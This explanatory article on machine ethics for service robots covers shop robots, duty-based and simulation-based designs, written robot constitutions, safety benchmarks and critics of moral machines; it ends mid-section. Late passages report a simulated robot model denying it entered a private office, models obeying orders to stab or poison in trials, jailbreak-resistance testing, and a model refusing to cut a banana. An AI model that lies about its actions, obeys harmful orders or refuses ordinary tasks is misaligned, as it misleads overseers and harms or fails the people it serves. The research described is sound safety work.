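# Ethical behaviour in consumer-facing robots and what it means to users

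## Service robots and three meanings of "ethical robot"

Service robots are robots that deal directly with customers or users. They greet shoppers, take towels to hotel rooms, keep care-home residents company and clean people's floors. Some of this work has moral stakes. A robot that recommends products can steer a customer towards the wrong one, a robot in a bedroom can record things its owner never meant to share, and a robot that takes orders will eventually get one it should refuse. These risks have led to demand for "ethical robots", but the phrase has three meanings. It can mean that the robot acts rightly, that the people dealing with it approve of how it acts, or that they believe it can tell right from wrong.

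A robot's user is the person it serves, or the customer if a firm sells the service. The maker builds the robot, and the deployer is the firm that uses it to serve customers. For example, a hotel chain that buys delivery robots is a deployer, and its guests may never learn who made the robots.

### Service robots in 2026

The international standard, ISO 8373:2021, defines a service robot more broadly, as any robot "that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment", according to *World Robotics* (2025), the yearly survey by the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). This includes milking machines and sewer-inspection robots. The IFR separates consumer robots, which a layperson can set up and use safely, from professional robots, which need a trained operator. A shop robot has features of both, because the shop can train its staff but not the customers who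 ask the robot questions.

Marketing scholars use a narrower definition. In *Brave new world*, Wirtz, Patterson and colleagues (2018) describe service robots as autonomous, adaptable interfaces that "interact, communicate and deliver service to an organization's customers". Their definition includes voice assistants with no body, such as Amazon's Alexa. The ISO standard excludes these because it requires robots to have moving parts.

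IFR counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, up 24%, and almost 34.2 million consumer ones, up 37% (press release published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Hospitality was the second-largest professional use, after transport and logistics. These figures cover only the 238 suppliers in IFR's sample, so they are a minimum for the whole market. Only about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots were sold in 2025. Most humanoids do specialised jobs, and a person often operates them remotely.

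Several of the newest deployments are in Chinese shops. At the end of September 2026, the cookware company ASD put 100 humanoid robots made by AgiBot into 100 of its stores for three days. They greeted customers, showed them to the right shelf, explained and recommended pans, and handed out coupons. ASD counted 95,400 customers and 289,300 exchanges, according to *一口锅与一台机器人的相遇* (2026), a promotional article on the Chinese news portal 中华网. That is about three exchanges per customer, which is little to judge a robot on. 星島日報's *AI人形機械人進駐廚具門市 人機協同帶動銷售增長* (2026), a newspaper article on the same trial, reports sales of about 2.23 million yuan, with the stores up 39% on average. Not all of that can be attributed to the robots, because ASD launched a trade-in campaign in the same stores at the same time. No one published a figure for how many customers bought a pan that suited them.

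Other service robots fetch goods more than they advise customers. Four stores with wheeled humanoid assistants opened in Hefei in August, and Xinhua's *Wheeled robot shop assistants now serve customers in China's Hefei* (2026) describes robots that recognise goods, pick them up and hand them over. People's Daily Online's *In E China's Hefei, robots break out of the exhibition hall* (2026) describes Xiaomai, a robot at the Hefei firm Zerith Robotics that takes spoken orders and chats with customers while they wait. In November, six AgiBot humanoids staffed a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that two of them did not perform well enough to stay on.

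The way these machines talk has changed most. ASD's chairman, Chen Helin, told 中华网 that AgiBot supplies the robot's body and its "large model" technology, the kind of general-purpose AI that also runs chatbots, while ASD supplies the stores and the records of real conversations. The two companies plan to spend six months to a year refining a model for retail. Older shop robots picked their replies from a script, but a large language model composes new ones, so a customer may now act on a sentence that nobody at the maker or the deployer wrote or approved.

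### The robot's ethics and the ethics of the people behind it

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could follow or reason with ethical standards. The conduct of the people who build, sell and use robots is a separate subject, although almost every real case involves both.

A retailer that sets its robots to put the most profitable pan at the top of every list of recommendations has made a moral choice. No theory of robots is needed to ask whether that choice was fair. A dishonest human assistant misleads only the customers at one counter, but service robots, as Wirtz and colleagues point out, can behave identically across a whole chain. Machine ethics concerns whether the robot could detect that the setting was about to mislead a particular customer, and what it should do if it could.

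People can call the robot's conduct wrong without blaming the robot. Its advice can fail a moral standard while all the blame belongs to the retailer, the maker, or an engineer who forgot to test something.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Machines differ widely in how far ethics is built into them, and the usual classification comes from the philosopher James Moor of Dartmouth College. His 2009 essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with the *ethical-impact agent*, which is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time, and so does a hotel delivery robot that blocks the corridor for a guest in a wheelchair.

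An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's example is the cash machine, which must dispense the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals. A care-home robot that stops when its bumper touches a leg is also an implicit ethical agent, as is a shop robot whose software lets it quote only the shelf price. Vices can be built in just as easily. Moor cites a computer that a virus has caused to send spam, and the retailer's robot with its profit-ranked list is a similar case, though it looks more respectable.

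An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. If an elderly woman fell and asked her household robot not to tell her daughter, such a robot would weigh her privacy against the danger of a second fall, and might decide differently for a bruise than for a blow to the head. Moor describes these machines as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", and he wanted the field to aim for them.

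A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human. A service robot would qualify if it understood what it was doing to the customer, meant to do it and could have chosen otherwise. Moor did not expect such a robot in the foreseeable future, if ever, and thought that robot ethics could proceed without settling the question.

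The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents can be blurry. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the essay, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference may sometimes be one of degree, and that an explicit agent need only "act as if it had" general principles. The later essay drops the "as if". The distinction between having principles and acting as if one had them matters for robots that run on language models. Such a robot can discuss the fallen woman's privacy fluently, which looks like explicit ethical agency, but fluency alone does not establish that the principles it recites influence what it then does.

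Moor's kinds describe how a machine works, and a machine of any kind can still behave badly. He illustrates this with an imaginary program that stores years as two digits. It compares dates correctly through 1999 and wrongly from 2000 on. The same program goes from doing good to doing harm because the world around it has changed.

### The shop robot

An example shows the difference between behaving ethically and seeming to. A customer in a cookware shop holds up two pans and asks the robot whether the more expensive one is better. She has told the robot that she cooks for herself on a small hob, so the cheaper pan suits her. The shop earns more on the expensive one. She doesn't know this, but the software that ranks the products factors it in.

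Xinhua's *Humanoid robots as your new cookware shopping buddy* (2026) asks shoppers, "Would you trust a tech buddy to pick your next pot?" Trust is difficult partly because the robot could mislead a shopper without saying anything false. If she asks whether a more expensive pan is better, "yes" may well be true because the pan is better made, but that answer would also sell her something she has no use for.

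*Ethical conduct* is what the robot does, judged by a stated moral standard and all the relevant facts, including those the user cannot see. The standard has to be stated because people disagree about standards. One modest standard is that a seller should answer truthfully and not exploit the customer's ignorance. By that standard, the robot should recommend the cheaper pan. It is less clear whether the robot should also volunteer the shop's profit margin, though a stricter standard might require it.

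*Perceived ethical conduct* is how far users judge the robot's behaviour to be right, based on what they can see. The customer can see the two pans, their prices and that the robot is polite, but she can't see the profit margin or whether the robot treats other customers better. Wirtz and colleagues raise this last possibility, noting that a firm could program its robots to favour more "valuable" customers.

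*Perceived robot morality* is how far users believe that a robot can tell right from wrong. It is a judgment about the robot itself, whereas perceived ethical conduct is a judgment about something the robot did. The belief may be false. If a hidden operator is supplying the answers, for example, the customer may be attributing that person's moral judgment to the robot.

Each of the three can occur without the other two:

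- **Ethical conduct alone.** The robot tells her, rather abruptly, to buy the cheaper pan. She suspects that the shop is clearing old stock, thinks it wrong to push it on her, and takes the robot for a talking price list. The advice was right all the same.
- **Perceived ethical conduct alone.** The robot recommends the dearer pan warmly and mentions its excellent coating. She is pleased with the service and would say that the robot treated her properly, though she still thinks of it as a gadget with no idea of right and wrong. It has just cost her money for the shop's benefit.
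- **Perceived robot morality alone.** The robot recommends the dearer pan, and she happens to know the trade and spots what is going on. She believes that the robot knows better, so she is angrier with it than she would be with a badly designed website. Its conduct was wrong, she judges it wrong, and her belief in its moral understanding is what makes her resent it.

A questionnaire can measure the two kinds of perception fairly directly, but not ethical conduct, because the customer in the second case would rate the robot highly. Sales figures cannot measure ethical conduct either, since the same customer also bought the more expensive pan.

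### Why people respond socially to machines

Research on human-computer interaction offers an explanation for why people may resent a shop robot, under the name "computers are social actors". In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found that people apply social rules to ordinary computers. In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when the request for a rating came from that computer than when it came from a different one, much as they might soften criticism to someone's face. Most such people would deny that a computer has feelings. The usual explanation is that a few cues, such as language, taking turns and doing a job that a person normally does, trigger social habits before people think about what the machine is.

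A robot that speaks, turns its head and wears a staff badge gives more of these cues than a desktop computer did. Wirtz and colleagues use the term "automated social presence" for a robot's capacity to make customers feel that they are in company. They also expect this effect to have limits, since customers may enjoy a robot's display of warmth and still know that it feels nothing. Responding socially to a robot is therefore different from perceiving it as moral, and a customer may thank it without thinking that it has a conscience.

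### Two ways of judging what the robot did

Two kinds of moral standard recur in research on robots. *Utilitarian* judgment is based on the total consequences of an act for everyone it affects. *Deontological* judgment is based on duties or rules, such as the duty not to deceive, which good consequences do not simply override.

A utilitarian and a deontologist usually agree that the robot in the shop should not mislead the customer. But they can disagree if, for example, the shop is close to failing, the extra profit would help to keep three people in work, and the customer is rich and will never notice the difference. A utilitarian has to count all of that, and might conclude that selling her the more expensive pan does more good than harm, though a utilitarian would also have to count the damage to trust if such practices spread. A deontologist can accept all of these facts and still object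 that the robot misled her.

Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* argues that it is much easier to see how to build a robot that compares outcomes than one that acts from duty. This seems right for duties that call for interpretation, such as treating a customer with respect, but wrong for simple prohibitions. For example, a programmer could quickly enforce the duty never to quote a false price.

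### Three views of the design goal

Designers who want an ethical service robot can have three different aims. Many in machine ethics want a robot that reasons about ethics, roughly Moor's explicit agent, because no list of rules will cover everything that happens in a shop or a bedroom. Their critics want a safe product from a responsible firm, and worry that talk of the robot's own ethics lets the firm avoid responsibility. A third group, with roots in psychology, wants a robot that meets people's moral expectations of it, which requires a set of abilities known as moral competence. All three groups would have the shop robot recommend the cheaper pan, but they disagree about what should happen in a case that nobody foresaw, and about whether customers' approval shows that a robot behaves ethically or only that it is polite. They also disagree about whether a robot should ever refuse or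 correct the person it serves, and about whose ethics it should follow when the customer, the deployer and the wider society want different things. Some of these disagreements depend on facts about users, especially whether they hold a robot to the standards they would apply to a human assistant and whether they notice when it falls short.

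## The case for robots that reason about ethics

The best-known advocates of giving robots ethical reasoning are Moor, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, and Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. Wallach and Allen surveyed ways of building such robots in their book *Moral Machines* (2009), and the Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, built some of the first. None of them requires the robot to be conscious or to deserve blame. Wallach and Allen's nearer goal is "functional morality", the ability to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them.

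### Why the designers' own ethics may not be enough

One argument is that designers cannot foresee everything. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn makes it in lecture slides (Misselhorn, in *Programmierte Moral*). She argues that as machines become more complex and autonomous, they have to regulate their own behaviour, which brings them into situations that call for moral decisions. They therefore need some capacity to make such decisions themselves. Suppose that a household robot is tidying up before guests arrive and finds a letter from a clinic on the table, a situation its designers probably never considered. Leaving the letter out exposes its owner's private business, but putting it away may mean that she misses an appointment.

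Another argument is that some settings involve moral choices whatever the designer intends. Misselhorn's example is a care system that reminds people to eat, drink and take their medicine. Its designer must decide how often and how insistently it reminds them, and when it should call the family or a doctor if someone hasn't moved for a while. The person's health, privacy and freedom to decide can conflict with one another and with the family's worry. A designer who picks a reminder every thirty minutes because it is a round number has still decided how much nagging a person must put up with for the sake of their health.

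This second argument shows that the robot's behaviour will reflect ethical choices, but not that the robot has to make them. A thoughtful designer could choose the reminder interval in advance, which would make the robot one of Moor's implicit agents. The case therefore depends mostly on how often robots face situations that no fixed setting handles well and no human is available to judge. Even reminders are hard to handle with a fixed setting, because the right interval for insulin is wrong for a vitamin pill. The problem is larger for robots that run on language models, because they accept almost any request. Critics of artificial moral agents reply that firms should keep robots out of such situations.

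The Andersons also value explicit principles because a robot that has them can explain why it acted as it did. Misselhorn adds that programming morality may improve human moral reflection. That seems plausible, if only because a programmer has to spell out things that people usually leave vague.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods

In 2005, Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit sorted the ways of building a moral machine into three types. A *top-down* method starts from a general principle and works out what it requires in each case. In a *bottom-up* method, the machine learns to behave acceptably from examples or experience, without anyone stating a principle. *Hybrid* methods combine the two.

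Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the most famous top-down proposal. They require a robot to protect humans, to obey them unless that would harm someone, and to preserve itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. Asimov wrote stories about how the laws go wrong, such as *Runaround* (1942), in which a robot is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place and runs in circles because the order and its self-preservation balance exactly. Programming a machine to maximise total welfare, as utilitarianism prescribes, is also a top-down method, but the machine would have to predict and compare everyone's welfare.

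Fink, Maresch and Gartner (2023), in *Programmed to do good*, propose a top-down test based on Kant's categorical imperative. Kant asks a person to state the maxim, or personal rule, behind an intended act and consider whether they could will everyone to follow it. Fink and colleagues want the robot's software to simulate this thought experiment for each possible action. The robot may act only if the result also agrees with a consensus the community reached in public debate. In the cookware shop, the maxim might be "mislead customers whenever the shop would profit". This maxim fails because if every shop robot followed it, customers would stop asking robots for advice and the trick would no longer work.

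Fink and colleagues chose Kant because they think a robot cannot justify harming one person by showing that others gain more. Utilitarians would reject this outright. Fink and colleagues do allow a community to consider usefulness when it debates its laws.

The proposal is somewhat at odds with its own premises. Fink and colleagues follow Hume in holding that no one can derive what a robot ought to do from facts about the past or present. But they would determine the community's consensus from "big data covering scientific publications and media releases", which is a record of what people have said. A robot built this way might treat prevailing opinion as duty. The result also depends on how the maxim is worded. "Recommend the better-made product when a customer asks which is better" sounds fine as a universal law, but a robot that followed it would sell the customer the wrong pan. Fink and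 colleagues acknowledge that communities differ and that the simulation needs a lot of data and computing power. They also acknowledge that the project would be expensive, and suggest a global tax on robots to fund it. They supply a framework but no maxims, and they have not built a robot that uses it.

Bottom-up methods don't require anyone to state a principle. A robot might learn from people's ratings of its behaviour, or by imitating people whose conduct others admire. It can then pick up distinctions that nobody has put into words. But it also learns whatever is wrong with its examples. A shop robot that learned from the best human salespeople, for instance, might learn to steer customers towards expensive pans. It may also be hard to find out afterwards why the robot acted as it did in a particular case.

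Misselhorn thinks the best method depends on what the machine is for and where people use it. A group at Georgia Tech and Penn State goes further and wants one robot to switch between ethical theories. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) reports the group's survey on what people consider acceptable. They asked 100 laypeople and 22 ethics experts about deception in two tasks. In one, an older adult with memory problems becomes frustrated while learning to sort pills. In the other, a frustrated child is losing at Connect Four, and the adult or robot playing against them could lose on purpose. The laypeople gave their own opinions, while the experts said what each of several ethical theories implied.

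When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games of Connect Four in a row, the laypeople were clearly less willing to accept deception over the pills than over the game. So were the experts when they applied utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics or the ethics of care (which puts relationships and dependence at the centre), but not significantly so when they applied social justice theory. When the adult and the child had each made a single mistake, the ethics of care was the only theory to show a significant difference. With 22 experts, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none. Perhaps more important for programmers, the experts answered "uncertain" 22% of the time about the pills and 38% of the time about the game. It is hard to program a theory from the top down if specialists often can't tell what it implies in situations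 like these.

### The Andersons' medication reminders

The Andersons' method takes its duties from philosophy and learns from cases how to balance them. They started from W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher who held that people have several *prima facie* duties, each binding unless a weightier one overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for telling which duty is weightier in a given case, and the Andersons wanted a program to find one.

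The method has four steps:

1. People choose the duties. For medical decisions, the Andersons used respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good.
2. They score each possible action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction.
3. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's, which gives one difference per duty.
4. It then learns from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action. It begins with a rule so loose that it accepts every preference, including the wrong ones, and raises the minimum difference for each duty until the wrong ones drop out. If a single set of minimums can't cover all the right answers, it adds another set as an alternative.

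The Andersons first tried this in about 2006 with a program, MedEthEx, that determines whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade them. In one training case, a patient's irrational fear of medicine leads him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, and the right answer is to try again. These duties and scores allowed only 18 possible cases. The program learned from four and gave the answers that ethicists endorsed on the other 14. Its rule was to challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a great deal of good. To the Andersons' knowledge, nobody had stated that rule before.

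The Andersons then applied the approach to a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. For each drug, a doctor enters when the patient should take it, how much harm missing it could do and how soon, how much good it does, and how soon that good would be lost. The robot recalculates the scores as time passes. If the patient says "later", the robot waits, because reminding him again straight away would override his wishes for almost no gain. As the harm gets closer, the robot reminds him again and eventually tells the doctor. If missing the drug would do little harm, the robot might never call anyone. By 2010 the Andersons had this running on Nao, a small commercial humanoid. They described it as the first robot to have its behaviour guided by an ethical principle.

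A later program, GenEth, helps ethicists develop principles for other settings. The Andersons tested it by asking five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about what a machine should do, and 123 of the ethicists' 140 answers (88%) matched GenEth's. That is good agreement, but people had already broken the cases down into duties and scores.

### The shop robot, scored by duties

The following invented example applies the Andersons' method to the customer with the small hob, for whom the cheaper pan is the right one. The duties are honesty, the customer's benefit and the shop's interest.

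| | Honesty | Customer's benefit | Shop's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the cheaper pan | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Recommend the dearer pan | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Difference (cheaper minus dearer) | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Minimum difference in the rule | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Under the rule in the last row, one recommendation beats another if it is at least 3 points more honest, no worse for the customer, and no more than 3 points worse for the shop. The cheaper pan scores 4, 3 and −3 relative to the more expensive one, which meets all three conditions, so the robot recommends it. The more expensive pan's relative scores are −4, −3 and 3, so it fails the conditions on honesty and the customer's benefit. Its advantage for the shop cannot make up for this because the rule does not add scores across duties.

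People made most of the decisions behind this rigorous-looking calculation before the arithmetic began. Somebody decided to count the shop's interest as a duty, which has some justification, since human assistants owe their employers some loyalty. But if the cheaper pan had scored −2 for the shop instead of −1, the difference would have been −4, below the minimum, and the robot could not have put that pan first, however honest and useful the advice. The example also leaves out the interests of other customers and of the staff whose commission depends on the sale.

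The scores are just as open to dispute. A manager might argue that the more expensive pan is better made, so recommending it is not false and should score 0 for honesty. The difference in honesty then falls from 4 to 2, below the minimum of 3, and the cheaper pan no longer wins. The more expensive pan does not win either, because recommending it is still the less honest choice, so the robot has no answer.

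Training cases matter because very different rules can fit the same few examples. Suppose the program has seen only the case in the table. "Prefer the option that is at least 1 point more honest" fits it, and so does "prefer the option that is at least 1 point better for the customer". Then a customer is about to spend too much on a copper pan, and the robot could stop her by falsely saying the pan is out of stock. If the truth scores (2, 0, 1) and the lie scores (−2, 1, −1), the robot would tell the truth under the first rule but lie under the second. Whoever picks the next training case therefore decides which rule the robot learns, and the shop could easily be the one that picks it.

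The Andersons' answer is to train machines only on cases where ethicists agree, and to keep them from acting on their own where there is no agreement. This restriction is sensible, but in retail it might exclude many questions, including how far a seller may go in praising its own goods.

### Winfield's consequence engine

In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave their robot a "consequence engine" instead of a list of duties to balance. This onboard simulator contains a model of the robot, nearby people or robots, and the surroundings.

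The robot lists the moves it could make next, runs each one in the simulator, and rates how safe the outcome would be for itself and for any human. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it continues its own task. Otherwise, it picks the move that is safest for the human, even at some risk to itself. It then repeats the process with new sensor data.

Winfield's group tested this with small wheeled robots on a table-top arena with a marked "hole". One robot ran the consequence engine, and others without it stood in for humans who weren't looking where they were going. When one "human" headed for the hole, the robot intercepted it every time. When two headed for the hole at once, the robot often dithered. In 14 of 33 runs it saved neither, because it kept recalculating which one to go for until it was too late.

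An engineer could stop the dithering by having the robot stick to its first choice, but the simulator doesn't determine which one it should choose first, which is the moral question. Somebody also has to decide which outcomes count as bad. Winfield and Dieter Vanderelst later pointed out that changing the part of the program that rates outcomes can turn such a robot from helpful to competitive or even aggressive.

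The method is better suited to avoiding collisions than to selling things. A simulator can predict fairly reliably that a robot in a corridor is about to run into an old woman's walking frame. To apply the method to selling pans, the robot would have to predict what the customer will cook over the next few years and how she will feel about the money she spent.

### LADYBIRD, the vacuum cleaner that spares insects

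Oliver Bendel, who teaches machine ethics at a Swiss university of applied sciences, prefers simple machines with a narrow moral task. His best-known design is LADYBIRD, a robot vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds. An ordinary vacuum cleaner sucks up any insect in its path, though its manufacturer didn't set out to kill insects. This makes it a good example of a choice with unintended moral content.

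Bendel's tool is the *annotated decision tree*. A decision tree is a chart of questions with an action at the end of each branch. LADYBIRD's questions are, in effect, whether something is in the way, whether it is an animal, and whether it is of a kind to spare. If so, the robot stops; otherwise it carries on cleaning. The annotations give the moral reason for a branch, for example that one should not kill an animal without need. Telepolis' *Service Robots in Public Spaces* mentions annotated decision trees as a way to justify a machine's morally relevant decisions explicitly. Bendel's students built a prototype in 2017 that used colour to pick out ladybirds.

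The annotations in LADYBIRD's decision tree are for the people who build, check or buy the robot. The robot itself doesn't use them, so in Moor's terms it is closer to an implicit agent than to an explicit one. It can't handle situations that the tree leaves out, but anyone can see from the tree what it will do and object. A buyer might ask why it spares ladybirds but not spiders, and learn that the reason is sentiment. Bendel has also proposed letting owners set such preferences themselves.

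### Written constitutions for robots run by language models

Until recently, a programmer could not give a robot a moral rule in words. In 2009, a roboticist said of Asimov's laws, "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that it no longer applies, since language models take instructions in English. At Google DeepMind, they wrote *constitutions* for robots, which are lists of plain-language rules placed before every request to the model. Anthropic has a document of the same kind for its general-purpose language models, but uses it in training as well. *Claude's Constitution* describes its content as directly shaping the model's behaviour.

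Most of DeepMind's rules come from a bottom-up process that starts with a photograph of a home or office taken during robot trials. A model suggests a risky change to the scene, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The model then generates contexts and instructions for the new scene, some good and some bad, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. A scene with a chainsaw produced the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Another program merges thousands of rules into a shorter list, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones.

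In a further step, *auto-amending*, the model imagines a case in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot surgeon from making an incision, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, which draws on these images, on injury reports from about 100 American hospital emergency departments, and on invented dilemmas. The model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with human judges. Guessing gets about 50%. The team also ran an "adversarial" version in which the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution. The results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro included these:

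| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution (128 rules, amended ten times) | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues report 84.3% as their top result, but most of the improvement comes from the adversarial test. In normal use, the model scored about four points higher with the best constitution than with no rules, and some of that gain may come from the wording, because the model without rules answered a vaguer question. A two-rule constitution about behaving like a good person scored 88.8% in normal use, slightly better than the 128 rules, but only 61.3% in the adversarial test. The long constitution mainly helps when someone has corrupted the model's own values. It also runs to about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, which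 slows the robot down and makes the rules hard to check.

Rules written in words also need interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues decline to call this an error, since some people would agree. They don't recommend a universal constitution and expect each hospital, factory or country to edit its own. Someone must therefore still choose the rules, as someone had to choose the duties and the training cases, but anyone can now read the text and change it.

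### From good answers to good actions

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark that tests more closely what a robot's model can see and do, and reported results for the leading models of September 2025. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. When they read such scenarios as text, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging whether a proposed action would help, with a top score of 74%. When the danger appeared in a video, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Anthropic's model and by 40 for OpenAI's.

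The hardest part of the test gave each model a physical limit for its robot, such as a maximum weight, and asked it to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Training one of Google's robotics models on only 200 extra examples brought its rate below that of all the others. Training can therefore fix at least part of the problem, but the smaller, faster models that fit inside a robot generally did worse than the large ones.

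Google has since added two more benchmarks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a human for help when it is unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November and tests resistance to people who try to talk a robot out of its safeguards. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Google's figure of 99.5% for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

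Other recent results are much worse. In September 2026 a group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI systems controlled real two-armed robots and received five kinds of dangerous order. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that the orders included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals, and that the models went along without any special trick to get round their safeguards. The 97% in that headline is higher than 22 refusals in 300 would suggest, so the two articles probably count different things. On either count, a shop or care home could not rely on these models to refuse.

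*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) makes the most direct comparison between talking and acting. It tested Anthropic's five latest generally available models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in writing. When controlling the robot, however, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The larger Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these figures don't estimate how often a robot in a real home would do such things.

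Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, and a better principle about children and knives won't help a robot that doesn't realise it is handing a knife to a toddler. The denial is more troubling for the case for ethical reasoning, because Fable 5.1 had enough information to tell the truth and would nearly always have done so if the same situation had come up in writing. Moor's explicit agent has to act from its principles, but this model did not act on a principle it could apply in writing. Written tests can't detect this failure, and *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI, calls such tests a useful but limited guide to how these systems will behave.

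Google DeepMind treats the robot's judgment as one safeguard among several. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. They are grouped into physical, operational and "semantic" safety, which includes the model's ability to recognise what would be dangerous. For instance, a limit on how hard an arm can push still works when the model has misidentified who is standing in front of the robot.

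## The case for safe products and responsible firms

Some critics of machine ethics would build robots without moral judgment and rely on safeguards like the limit on the arm. They want makers to build service robots that are safe, reliable and honest, and they want both makers and deployers to be responsible for what the robots do.

The best-known statement of this view is *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), by van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two ethicists at Delft. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral questions without a person's input at the time. They examine seven reasons for building such robots, reject all seven, and call for a moratorium on selling the robots, though not on research.

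Two papers answer them point by point. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight researchers, including the Andersons and Winfield, who often disagree with each other. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue that some machines should reason morally but others, such as toasters, should not.

### Inevitability, harm and complexity

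Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that working in a hospital, care home or other place where people can get hurt doesn't give a robot a moral role. They are responding to machine ethicists, many of whom think robots will inevitably need moral reasoning because they will work in such places. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, software that analyses emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. A human operator still makes the decision, even though lives depend on these calls.

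Winfield, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, agrees that robots with moral reasoning are not inevitable. In the same paper, the philosopher Fabio Fossa objects that Corti is a poor example because it only advises emergency-line operators. If the whole line were automated, the software would take over whatever moral judgment the operators used to exercise. Similarly, a screen that shows stock levels to a shop assistant has no moral role, but a robot that replaces the assistant takes over deciding what to tell customers. A shop doesn't have to replace the assistant, but if it does, it also hands moral choices to the robot.

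Preventing harm is another common reason given for building moral machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that nobody has proposed morals as the remedy for other dangerous machines. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws away from small children. If machine ethicists only want safety, they should call the result a safe robot, because the word "moral" encourages users to believe that the robot cares about them. If they want more than safety, they should explain what else they want.

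Formosa and Ryan argue that safety is not enough when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, when a robot must choose whose safety comes first, or when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. A robot that is merely safe won't pull anyone out of a river, for example. Fossa gives a harsher example in Poulsen and colleagues, in which a very ill woman of sound mind decides to stop eating and her care robot keeps feeding her without injuring her.

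These cases show that physical safety is too narrow a goal, but a robot might meet a broader one without reasoning. A designer who had thought of Fossa's patient could make the robot stop and call a nurse when someone refuses food. Poulsen himself, who designs care robots, would combine the two approaches. He describes a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, to respect her independence, but takes them back if she is about to hit something.

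Designers can't think of everything, though, and machine ethicists argue that a robot too complex to predict needs morals of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where it works instead. Nobody can predict the program AlphaGo's next move, but this is harmless because all it can do is play Go. Robbins later called this kind of restriction "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone, whereas a humanoid robot washing them at a sink might. Formosa and Ryan reply that similar restrictions on driverless cars or care robots would remove much of their benefit.

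Restriction works better in some jobs than in others. A shop can confine its robot to questions about the stock and have it fetch a member of staff for anything else. But if a man at home refuses his heart tablets at three in the morning and nobody is on call, the robot cannot hand the decision to a person. The critics' case is therefore strong for shops and hotels but weaker for care at home.

### Trust, misuse and moral improvement

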